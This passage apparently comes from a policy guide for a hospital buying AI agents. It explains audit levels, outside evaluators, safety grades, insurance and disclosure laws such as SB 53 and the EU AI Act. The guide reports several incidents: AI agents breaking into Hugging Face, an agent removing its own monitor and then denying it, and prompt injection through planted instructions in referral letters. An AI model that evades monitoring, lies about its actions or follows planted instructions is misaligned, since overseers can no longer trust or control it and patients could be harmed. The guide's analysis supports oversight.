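| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, for a limited time | Much of what the supplier provides | Whether claims about that system hold up |
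| AAL-2 | More non-public information, including how the company manages risk | Less of what the supplier says | How well the company controls its main risks |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Little | The same, with much more confidence |
| AAL-4 | The same | Nothing that could hide a serious deception | That the supplier has not deceived the auditor about anything important |

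In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best current practice was at AAL-1. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier suppliers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider the top two levels neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet, and want suppliers, governments and philanthropists to fund research and pilots.

In the Hugging Face case, an auditor could read every log that OpenAI handed over and still not know whether somebody had altered the logs, or whether a model had run unlogged on another cluster. To rule that out, the auditor would need records that the supplier cannot falsify and enough people to read them. Wijk and colleagues had to use one of the models involved in the attack to do most of their reading. An auditor with that much access would also be a target for anyone who wanted to steal the model.

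Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, so that it lapses when, for example, the supplier changes the model. The hospital should ask the vendor whether any such change has happened since the date on the report.

This proposal has 48 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate models, and of a company that insures AI agents. These organisations could gain from more auditing. The scale is still useful, but the hospital should remember this when it reads that every supplier needs an audit.

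### What evaluation reports leave out

To place a report on this scale, a reader needs to know what the evaluator could see. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by suppliers and some by outsiders. They scored how fully each report covered nine items, giving 0 to 2 for each item. They did not judge the quality of the work, so a report could get full marks for outside review by admitting that there was none and justifying its absence.

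The reports did fairly well on what the evaluators had tested (1.25 on average) and how (1.15). They did worst on access and resources (0.35) and on "integrity" (0.15), which covers how the evaluator was chosen and who paid. Thirteen of the 20 gave no information about access, and none gave full information. Seventeen did not mention selection or payment. The three that gave some information were all by developers (Google and Cohere), while all seven reports by outside evaluators (METR, Apollo and the UK's AISI) scored zero on integrity. Only three of the 20 described the evaluators' backgrounds.

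Those reports are old for this industry, and the best evaluators have since become more open. For example, METR's summary of its work on Opus 5.5 disclosed how many days the work took, that METR was not paid, and what editing rights Anthropic had. Where a report omits such details, the hospital can ask its vendor what the evaluator could see and for how long, who chose the evaluator, who paid, and who could change the text.

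### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic now sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, which Reuters described on 15 October. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge the redactions publicly.

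METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and much more access. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents or practices, and can require only narrowly defined redactions.

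The tiers affect how the hospital should interpret an evaluator's silence. If SecureBio publishes nothing about the August report, the hospital won't know whether Anthropic withheld permission. An Anthropic veto is unlikely to explain silence from METR.

METR's team is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, but the comparison is too generous because bank examiners work for a public authority and the bank can't ask them to leave.

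The publication rights were hard to negotiate. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. One of its sources said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had published its own proposal, which asked developers to let reviewers interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access.

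#### What METR published in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a supplier can remove without a veto. Lorica summarises the work in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, without unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

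METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". The public knows this because METR had kept the right to say so. METR also lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. He also described METR's work as separate from the embedded evaluators, so it is not a test of the October terms.

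McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but it leaves the reader relying on METR's judgement, which is still better than relying on Anthropic's. METR took no payment but used free computing credits, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The November report also weakens a claim in the Opus 5.5 system card that had looked well supported. Anthropic stated in September that, by its internal measures, AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of a doubling. But METR's main measure has a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 times, so with the same 80% share, AI alone could have raised the pace to anywhere from 1.4 to 2.4 times the old rate. Anthropic may have measured something slightly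 different, and its claim may still be right, but a customer who was reassured by METR's ten-day test of Opus 5.5 should now be less sure.

### OpenAI's assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for such work, which include giving the company time to fix problems before the assessor publishes, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

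Apollo has the clearest published terms, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

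Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If the logs are missing, it needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps out rumours, but it could also exclude the best evidence of poor record-keeping.

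The other three assessors have different tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. METR can set its own priorities within that run. This could reveal a good deal about what the scoring rewarded, whereas OpenAI's system card does not. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

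Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. The hospital shouldn't count Goodfire's work as an audit, even if it is useful to OpenAI.

Critics argue that the arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's team can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing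 OpenAI.) OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

#### The October dismissals

Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

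OpenAI replied that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their public letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and repeated its commitment to outside assessors. The full statement appears in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

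Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. Private interviews, as METR proposed, would help, as long as the supplier could not work out who said what.

### Placing the arrangements on the scale

The levels below are estimates based on the published terms, not ratings by Brundage and colleagues.

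| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Opus 5.5 | One model for 10 business days | Anthropic could edit; METR approved the final text | AAL-1 |
| SecureBio's review for Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve | AAL-1 at most |
| METR's November report on Anthropic | Company data and about 15 interviews | METR, subject to redactions | AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2 |
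| METR's team inside Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's risk staff | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Could reach AAL-2 |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Apollo, subject to redactions and OpenAI's confirmation of staff statements | AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2 |
| METR at OpenAI | One very large training run | Terms unclear | AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2 |
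| Transluce at OpenAI | Approved models, documents and researchers | Terms unclear | AAL-1 |

METR's team inside Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2 because it can look into the company's incidents and practices as well as its models, and follow up on what it finds. It would still fall well short of AAL-3 because six people can't check everything, and they mostly have to trust that Anthropic's systems show them a complete record. Apollo covers training, testing and internal use, but for only one kind of risk.

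A narrow assessment at a lower level may be more useful to the hospital than a broad one at a higher level if it addresses the hospital's question. None of these assessments is likely to show whether the hospital's own records went into a training set. Anthropic's top tier excludes customer data, which protects patients but makes that question harder to investigate.

### When the supplier picks the assessor

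In each of these arrangements, the supplier chose the outsider. The best evidence on why this matters comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report the results to the state regulator. Normally, each plant picks and pays its auditor.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this system for some plants. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups and followed them for two years. In one group, 240 plants carried on as before. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of these auditors' measurements.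 In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. The engineers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives, rather than a few dishonest firms, caused the false reports. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the plants got nearly all of them together.

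AI evaluators face a different kind of pressure. METR doesn't take payment from the suppliers, but it can lose access, and Wijk and colleagues admitted that a similar worry had affected some of their drafting decisions. Even so, METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in May and received more access in October. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and a supplier with more to hide might never have invited METR.

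The accuracy of an AI evaluation is also much harder to check than that of a pollution audit. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again, but no instrument shows whether the risk from a model was really "low". The plants in Gujarat also had a regulator to fear, which gave them a reason to cut their pollution once the auditors began to report accurately.

#### Possible remedies

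Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and observe a waiting period when they move to or from a supplier. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The obvious candidate is a central fund that suppliers, insurers and large customers could pay into, with somebody other than the supplier choosing the auditor. Choosing at random would achieve less than it did in Gujarat, because only a few organisations can do this work and most already have relationships with the suppliers.

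Repeat checks are easier to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a random tenth of the first one's tests, and the first would know in advance that any test might be rerun. A hospital association could pay for repeat tests of a public model itself, if the supplier's terms allow it. To repeat work done inside the company, a second team would need the supplier to let it in.

Brundage and colleagues also propose a body, modelled on the one that oversees accountants in the United States, that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Customers could refuse to rely on unaccredited auditors, but a government would have to approve the body's standards.

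### What a safety grade tells a buyer

A rating avoids some of these problems because the supplier doesn't choose the rater or control what it publishes. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on the scale American universities use, from A (4 points) to F (0). Anthropic came first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

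The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public material, such as system cards and research papers, and from a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in each area and gave their reasons. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who leads a group that campaigns on AI regulation. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

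A buyer can't tell from the average whether the seven experts agreed. If one of them had graded OpenAI a full letter lower in every area, its average would have fallen by 0.14, and if two had, by 0.29, nearly a third of a letter. The hospital should therefore give little weight to a small difference between two companies. A difference of a whole letter is much less likely to depend on one or two experts.

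The date is at least as important. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, more than a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect the break-in, the October monitoring failures or the dismissals. If a vendor quotes the grade in December, it is quoting an assessment based on evidence from early June or before.

A hospital may also have different priorities from the panel. The index covers existential safety, meaning how prepared a company is to control very advanced AI, and no company got more than a C− for it. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic's military work. These issues may matter to the hospital's board, but they don't show how well a model protects patient records. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran broader tests and used outside testers, and that grade is probably more relevant to the hospital than the overall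 grade.

The written comments are more useful than any of the grades. The institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before deploying a model broadly within the company. It also said it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the company's executives. The hospital can send either comment to the supplier through its vendor and ask what has changed.

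### Certificates for agents

The vendor can have its own agent certified, regardless of what the supplier does. AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by an American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It covers areas including security, reliability and data handling. An outside auditor checks the vendor's controls, and testers try to make the agent fail, running new tests at least every three months.

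An AIUC-1 certificate, unlike a SOC 2 report, depends partly on how the agent behaves. That makes it more relevant to the hospital's worry about hostile referral letters, but the hospital learns almost nothing from it about how the supplier trained the model. The hospital should ask for the test results as well as the certificate. It needs to know whether the testers gave the agent access to records like its own, how many attacks succeeded, and whether the vendor has changed the model since the last round of tests. A vendor that switches models the day after a test could hold a valid certificate for nearly three months before anyone tests the new version.

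The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for agents. In principle this improves its incentives, because an insurer that has to pay for failures loses money if it certifies bad agents. The Gujarat auditors had no such reason to be accurate. But if another insurer covers the losses and the company earns a fee on each policy, it has more to gain from certifying many agents than from rejecting bad ones. Two of its staff co-wrote the audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues.

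### What insurance can show

Insurers could in theory do some of the hospital's checking for it. If an insurer tests two vendors' agents and charges one vendor three times as much for the same cover, the hospital can infer that the insurer considers that vendor's agent riskier. But an insurer that relies on a questionnaire knows little more than the hospital does, and there are too few past claims to show which answers predict losses.

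Insurers also have to worry about many insured vendors failing at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 vendors for $5 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. On average, the insurer pays out $5 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more claims in one year is less than one in a million. But if all 100 vendors' agents run on the same model and a bad update breaks them together, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then $500 million in one year. The average is the same, but a small insurer would not survive the $500 million loss.

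This is one reason insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for such exclusions quickly, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when buying from frontier suppliers.

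The hospital can also ask its vendor for its insurance policy. It should read the exclusions first, along with the limit for all claims in a year, since 20 hospitals may have to share that limit after one bad update. It should also check its own policies, because a malpractice insurer may treat a wrong dose differently if an AI agent sent it. If the vendor can't find anyone to insure it against leaked records, the hospital should ask what the insurers wanted to see and didn't get.

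## Using what the law makes suppliers disclose

Insurers and outside assessors see only what a supplier agrees to show them. Public authorities can demand more, but the hospital benefits directly only if the law also requires disclosure to customers or the public. The table shows who receives what under the main European and American laws, with the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 in the last row for comparison.

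| Source of the duty | Document | Who receives it | Can the hospital see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluation results and a description of training and testing | The EU's AI Office or national authorities, if they ask | No |
| EU AI Act | Documentation for companies that build on the model | The vendor | Only if the vendor may share it |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | The public | Yes |
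| EU AI Act | Serious incident reports | The AI Office | No |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | The public | Yes, except redactions |
| California SB 53 | Critical incident reports and summaries of the risks of internal use | The state's emergency office | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | The public | Yes, from 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit report | The state and the public | A summary and a redacted copy, from 2028 |
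| California AB 1405 | Details of registered AI auditors | A state agency, which publishes them | Yes, by 2029 |
| White House accord | Internal progress reports on safety controls | A committee of the supplier's board | No |

### What Europe sends to the vendor

The AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models keep two sets of documents. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, the first set covers the model's training and testing and "the results of its evaluation". The developer must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The second set is for companies that build the model into their own products, as the hospital's vendor does, and must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do.

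The European Commission's text of *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the vendor's set. These include the model's intended tasks, usage rules, release date, size, licence and technical requirements, and the type and origin of the data used for training and testing. Test results are not on the list, so a developer could supply every item without revealing how often the model followed an instruction planted in a referral letter, although the AI Office could demand the evaluation results.

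The vendor may still be able to get adversarial test results, because the list is only a minimum. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Under its *Transparency Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories promise to answer a vendor's request for further information within 14 days, except in unusual cases. The promise covers only information the vendor needs to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations or to meet its own duties under the Act, and the supplier may protect its trade secrets.

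The hospital could have its vendor ask the supplier how many attacks with planted instructions it tried on the model version named in the contract, how many succeeded, and which safeguards were on. The supplier would find it harder to withhold those three facts as trade secrets than to refuse a request for "all safety testing". Because the vendor has to keep confidential information to itself, it should ask in the same request for permission to show the hospital the answer. A vendor that sells only in the United States probably has no right to ask under the Act, but it can check whether the supplier has already prepared an answer for European vendors.

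The public summary of training content is less useful to the hospital. It may show whether the supplier trains on customers' data, but it won't show whether a particular hospital's records were included.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

In May 2026, European officials could examine a frontier model only if its developer let them. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access.

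Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that the office was also adding 38 staff and had opened confidential channels through which employees and users can report suspected violations. A European hospital that believes its supplier is breaking the Act can use one of these channels without first proving anything in court.

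The office sent its first binding requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. The first covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market, all topics close to the hospital's own questions. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

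On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' break-ins. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, which a legal duty to report can't fix.

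In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Act may not cover the incidents. It has exemptions for research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Bloomberg's sources think the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

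Developers that sign the Code also agree to give the AI Office a safety report before they put one of the most advanced models on the market. The law firm BCLP notes that these developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two. Customers receive none of these documents. The hospital may learn more if the Commission publishes a decision, but the developer may have retired the model by then.

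### What California makes public

Much more of what California collects is public. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. Two of the ten are questions the hospital can't answer by testing: how the supplier protects unreleased models from theft or tampering, and how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Omitting either subject may now violate the law, so a customer knows that a missing section is significant, although a supplier can still cover a subject in two vague sentences.

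With each new or substantially modified model, a large supplier must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved, which it can do in its system card. The supplier defines "substantially modified" in its framework, so the hospital should check that definition. A compressed copy of a model might not qualify, and the supplier would then not have to publish a new report.

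Suppliers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they normally have to describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also give people a way to contact them, but they don't have to answer. Anyone, including a hospital, can report a critical safety incident to the state. The state's emergency office must review reports from developers but may decide whether to review reports from the public.

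#### Incidents that nobody has to report

SB 53 requires large suppliers to report incidents to the emergency office, normally within 15 days of discovering them, but not to warn customers. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests. From January 2027 the office will publish an anonymous yearly summary, so the hospital won't learn from it which supplier had which incident.

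The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Three of its four parts require actual harm:

- death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident

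The fourth part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The July break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met the fourth part. The agent that removed its own monitor in October and then denied it comes closer to meeting that part. But the supplier first judges whether catastrophic risk has increased, and it could reasonably conclude that one coding job did not increase it. If the hospital's agent texts a patient a fatal dose, the supplier has to report it only if the error counts as a loss of control. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the governor has asked for proposals to add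 a range of loss-of-control incidents to the list of what suppliers must report, including ones like the recent break-ins.

#### Penalties and the first year

California can fine a supplier up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, missing a report or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a supplier with annual revenue of $50 billion, $1 million is 0.002% of revenue. The European maximum, 3% of revenue, would be $1.5 billion. If the California penalty deters large suppliers, it will be mostly because of the publicity.

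SB 53, however, gives legal force to promises that customers can't enforce. While a safety framework is in effect, the attorney general can penalise a large supplier for ignoring it. The supplier can still drop a promise by changing the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Outsiders can't yet tell how well suppliers complied in the law's first year. They can see that a framework or report exists, but the incident reports and internal risk summaries are confidential, and the first anonymized summary is not due until 2027. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still treated some basic matters as the state's to decide, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

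The law follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

If an employee who works on critical safety risks reports a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, the supplier may not punish them for it. This protection does not cover reports to outside assessors, so a researcher who takes the same concern to METR would have to look for protection elsewhere. That gap matters after the October dismissals at OpenAI.

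### Compulsory audits and registered auditors

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Unlike California's law, it has no protection for whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither state requires an independent audit.

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in the summer of 2026, requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor once a year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must have shown competence in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The signed report must state whether the developer substantially complied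 or materially deviated, how the auditor worked and what conflicts of interest existed. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

This will be the best document the hospital can get under any of these laws, and it fills the gap that critics see in SB 53, but three weaknesses will remain.

The audit covers compliance with the law's framework requirements, so a supplier that promises little can pass easily. The hospital should read the audit alongside its own list of the supplier's commitments.

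According to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, the developer may also redact what it considers necessary to protect matters such as trade secrets and security, and the state also receives the redacted version. If an Illinois audit were redacted as heavily as METR's November report on Anthropic, the hospital would see a conclusion but little of the support for it.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat normally did. The ban on result-based fees prevents the most direct pressure, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again next year.

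California has chosen to regulate auditors instead of requiring audits. In September 2026 it enacted AB 1405, which creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes both laws. From 2029 nobody may sell an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without registering. Auditors may not check their own earlier work, or assign anyone who in the previous 12 months was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

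Neither law requires companies to buy an audit, but one allows an audit to reduce a company's liability for harm. This gives suppliers and vendors a reason to want an audit, but also a reason to choose a lenient auditor, so the independence rules matter. Once the register exists, the hospital can look up any auditor a vendor mentions to see which laws it audits against and what certifications it holds; until then, the hospital has to ask for this information.

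### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made four commitments in a White House accord (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, to give staff enough authority to stop the models from hacking other systems, to accept outside assessment, and to have a board-level committee read internal progress reports. The accord deals more directly with the summer's break-ins than SB 53 does, and it didn't have to wait until 2028. But if a company ignores it, neither the government nor a customer has any recourse under the accord itself.

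A voluntary promise can still gain legal force when a supplier uses it to sell. Federal law and state consumer laws ban deceptive business practices. Broadly, the government must show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable buyers, and that the claim mattered to their decision. Suppose a supplier falsely advertises that an outside assessor has tested its newest model, as the accord envisages. A state could sue the supplier over the advertisement, even though it had no duty to arrange the test.

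Several states are now testing how far this extends to claims about AI safety. On 14 October 2026, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI. According to Mint, an Indian business newspaper, they allege that the company promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing risks such as dangerous medical advice. They want penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. Texas has brought a similar case. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports that the Texas complaint also mentions professionals who were publicly embarrassed by wrong answers.

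No court has yet upheld these allegations. OpenAI says it works with experts to improve its safeguards and wants rules for the whole industry. The cases are mainly about consumers and children, not hospitals, but they could indirectly help business customers if internal test results become public as evidence.

An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An inquiry does not mean the agency has found a violation either, and customers may hear little about it unless the agency brings a case or settles one.

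#### Could the hospital sue?

The hospital cannot sue under the federal ban, because only the commission can enforce it. State laws vary. The Texas act, for example, lets business customers sue only if they have assets of less than $25 million, which would include many clinics but exclude a large private hospital group. The hospital can't seek penalties under SB 53 either, because only the attorney general can. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois and New York laws expressly rule out private lawsuits.

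A large hospital would probably have to rely on the ordinary law of fraud or misrepresentation. It would need to show that a statement was false, that it relied on the statement and that it lost money as a result. The "entire understanding" clause in Anthropic's terms may make it harder to argue that the customer relied on a system card. Another difficulty is that the hospital bought from a vendor, so the supplier may never have addressed it directly.

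Before signing, a customer can improve its legal position with little effort by saving the supplier's statement and recording in the purchasing file that the statement influenced its choice. The statement should be specific enough to be shown true or false, such as "We tested this version against 1,810 attacks." A court would probably treat "industry-leading safety" as sales talk.

#### Do lawsuits make suppliers say less?

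That difference gives suppliers a reason to be vague. Suppose a precise claim about planted instructions would earn a supplier an extra $1 million. If the claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a lawsuit would then cost $100 million, the expected cost is $2 million. The supplier does better to call its model "robust" and give no figures.

Some evidence of this effect comes from securities law. In 1995 Congress protected companies from many investor lawsuits over honest forecasts that turned out wrong. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that high-technology companies then published more forecasts, and that the increase was larger among companies at greater risk of being sued. SB 53 similarly protects statements that a supplier makes in good faith and that are reasonable at the time.

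Safety frameworks may have the same problem. Under SB 53, a supplier risks a penalty if it breaks a firm promise, but not if it never made one. This could help explain the weakened commitments in Zhu's study of silent revision, although the study doesn't establish a motive.

But investors can also sue a company that sold them shares while hiding a known risk. Anthropic's share prospectus, which Duball describes, lists risks including "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and errors and security failures by autonomous models. The hospital can read such a document for free. Its lists of risks tend to be long and general, but the company had a legal reason not to leave out a serious one.

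### Rules or private governance?

In SB 53, California's legislature found that the main developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. It concluded that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law standardises the subjects that suppliers must cover, but not the tests, the number of trials or the way they present results. A hospital that compares two suppliers' reports will still find different attacks, settings and definitions of failure.

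The second argument for audits is that they verify what suppliers disclose. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework". The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves buyers to judge it; on that comparison, the disclosures are worth reading because they are audited.

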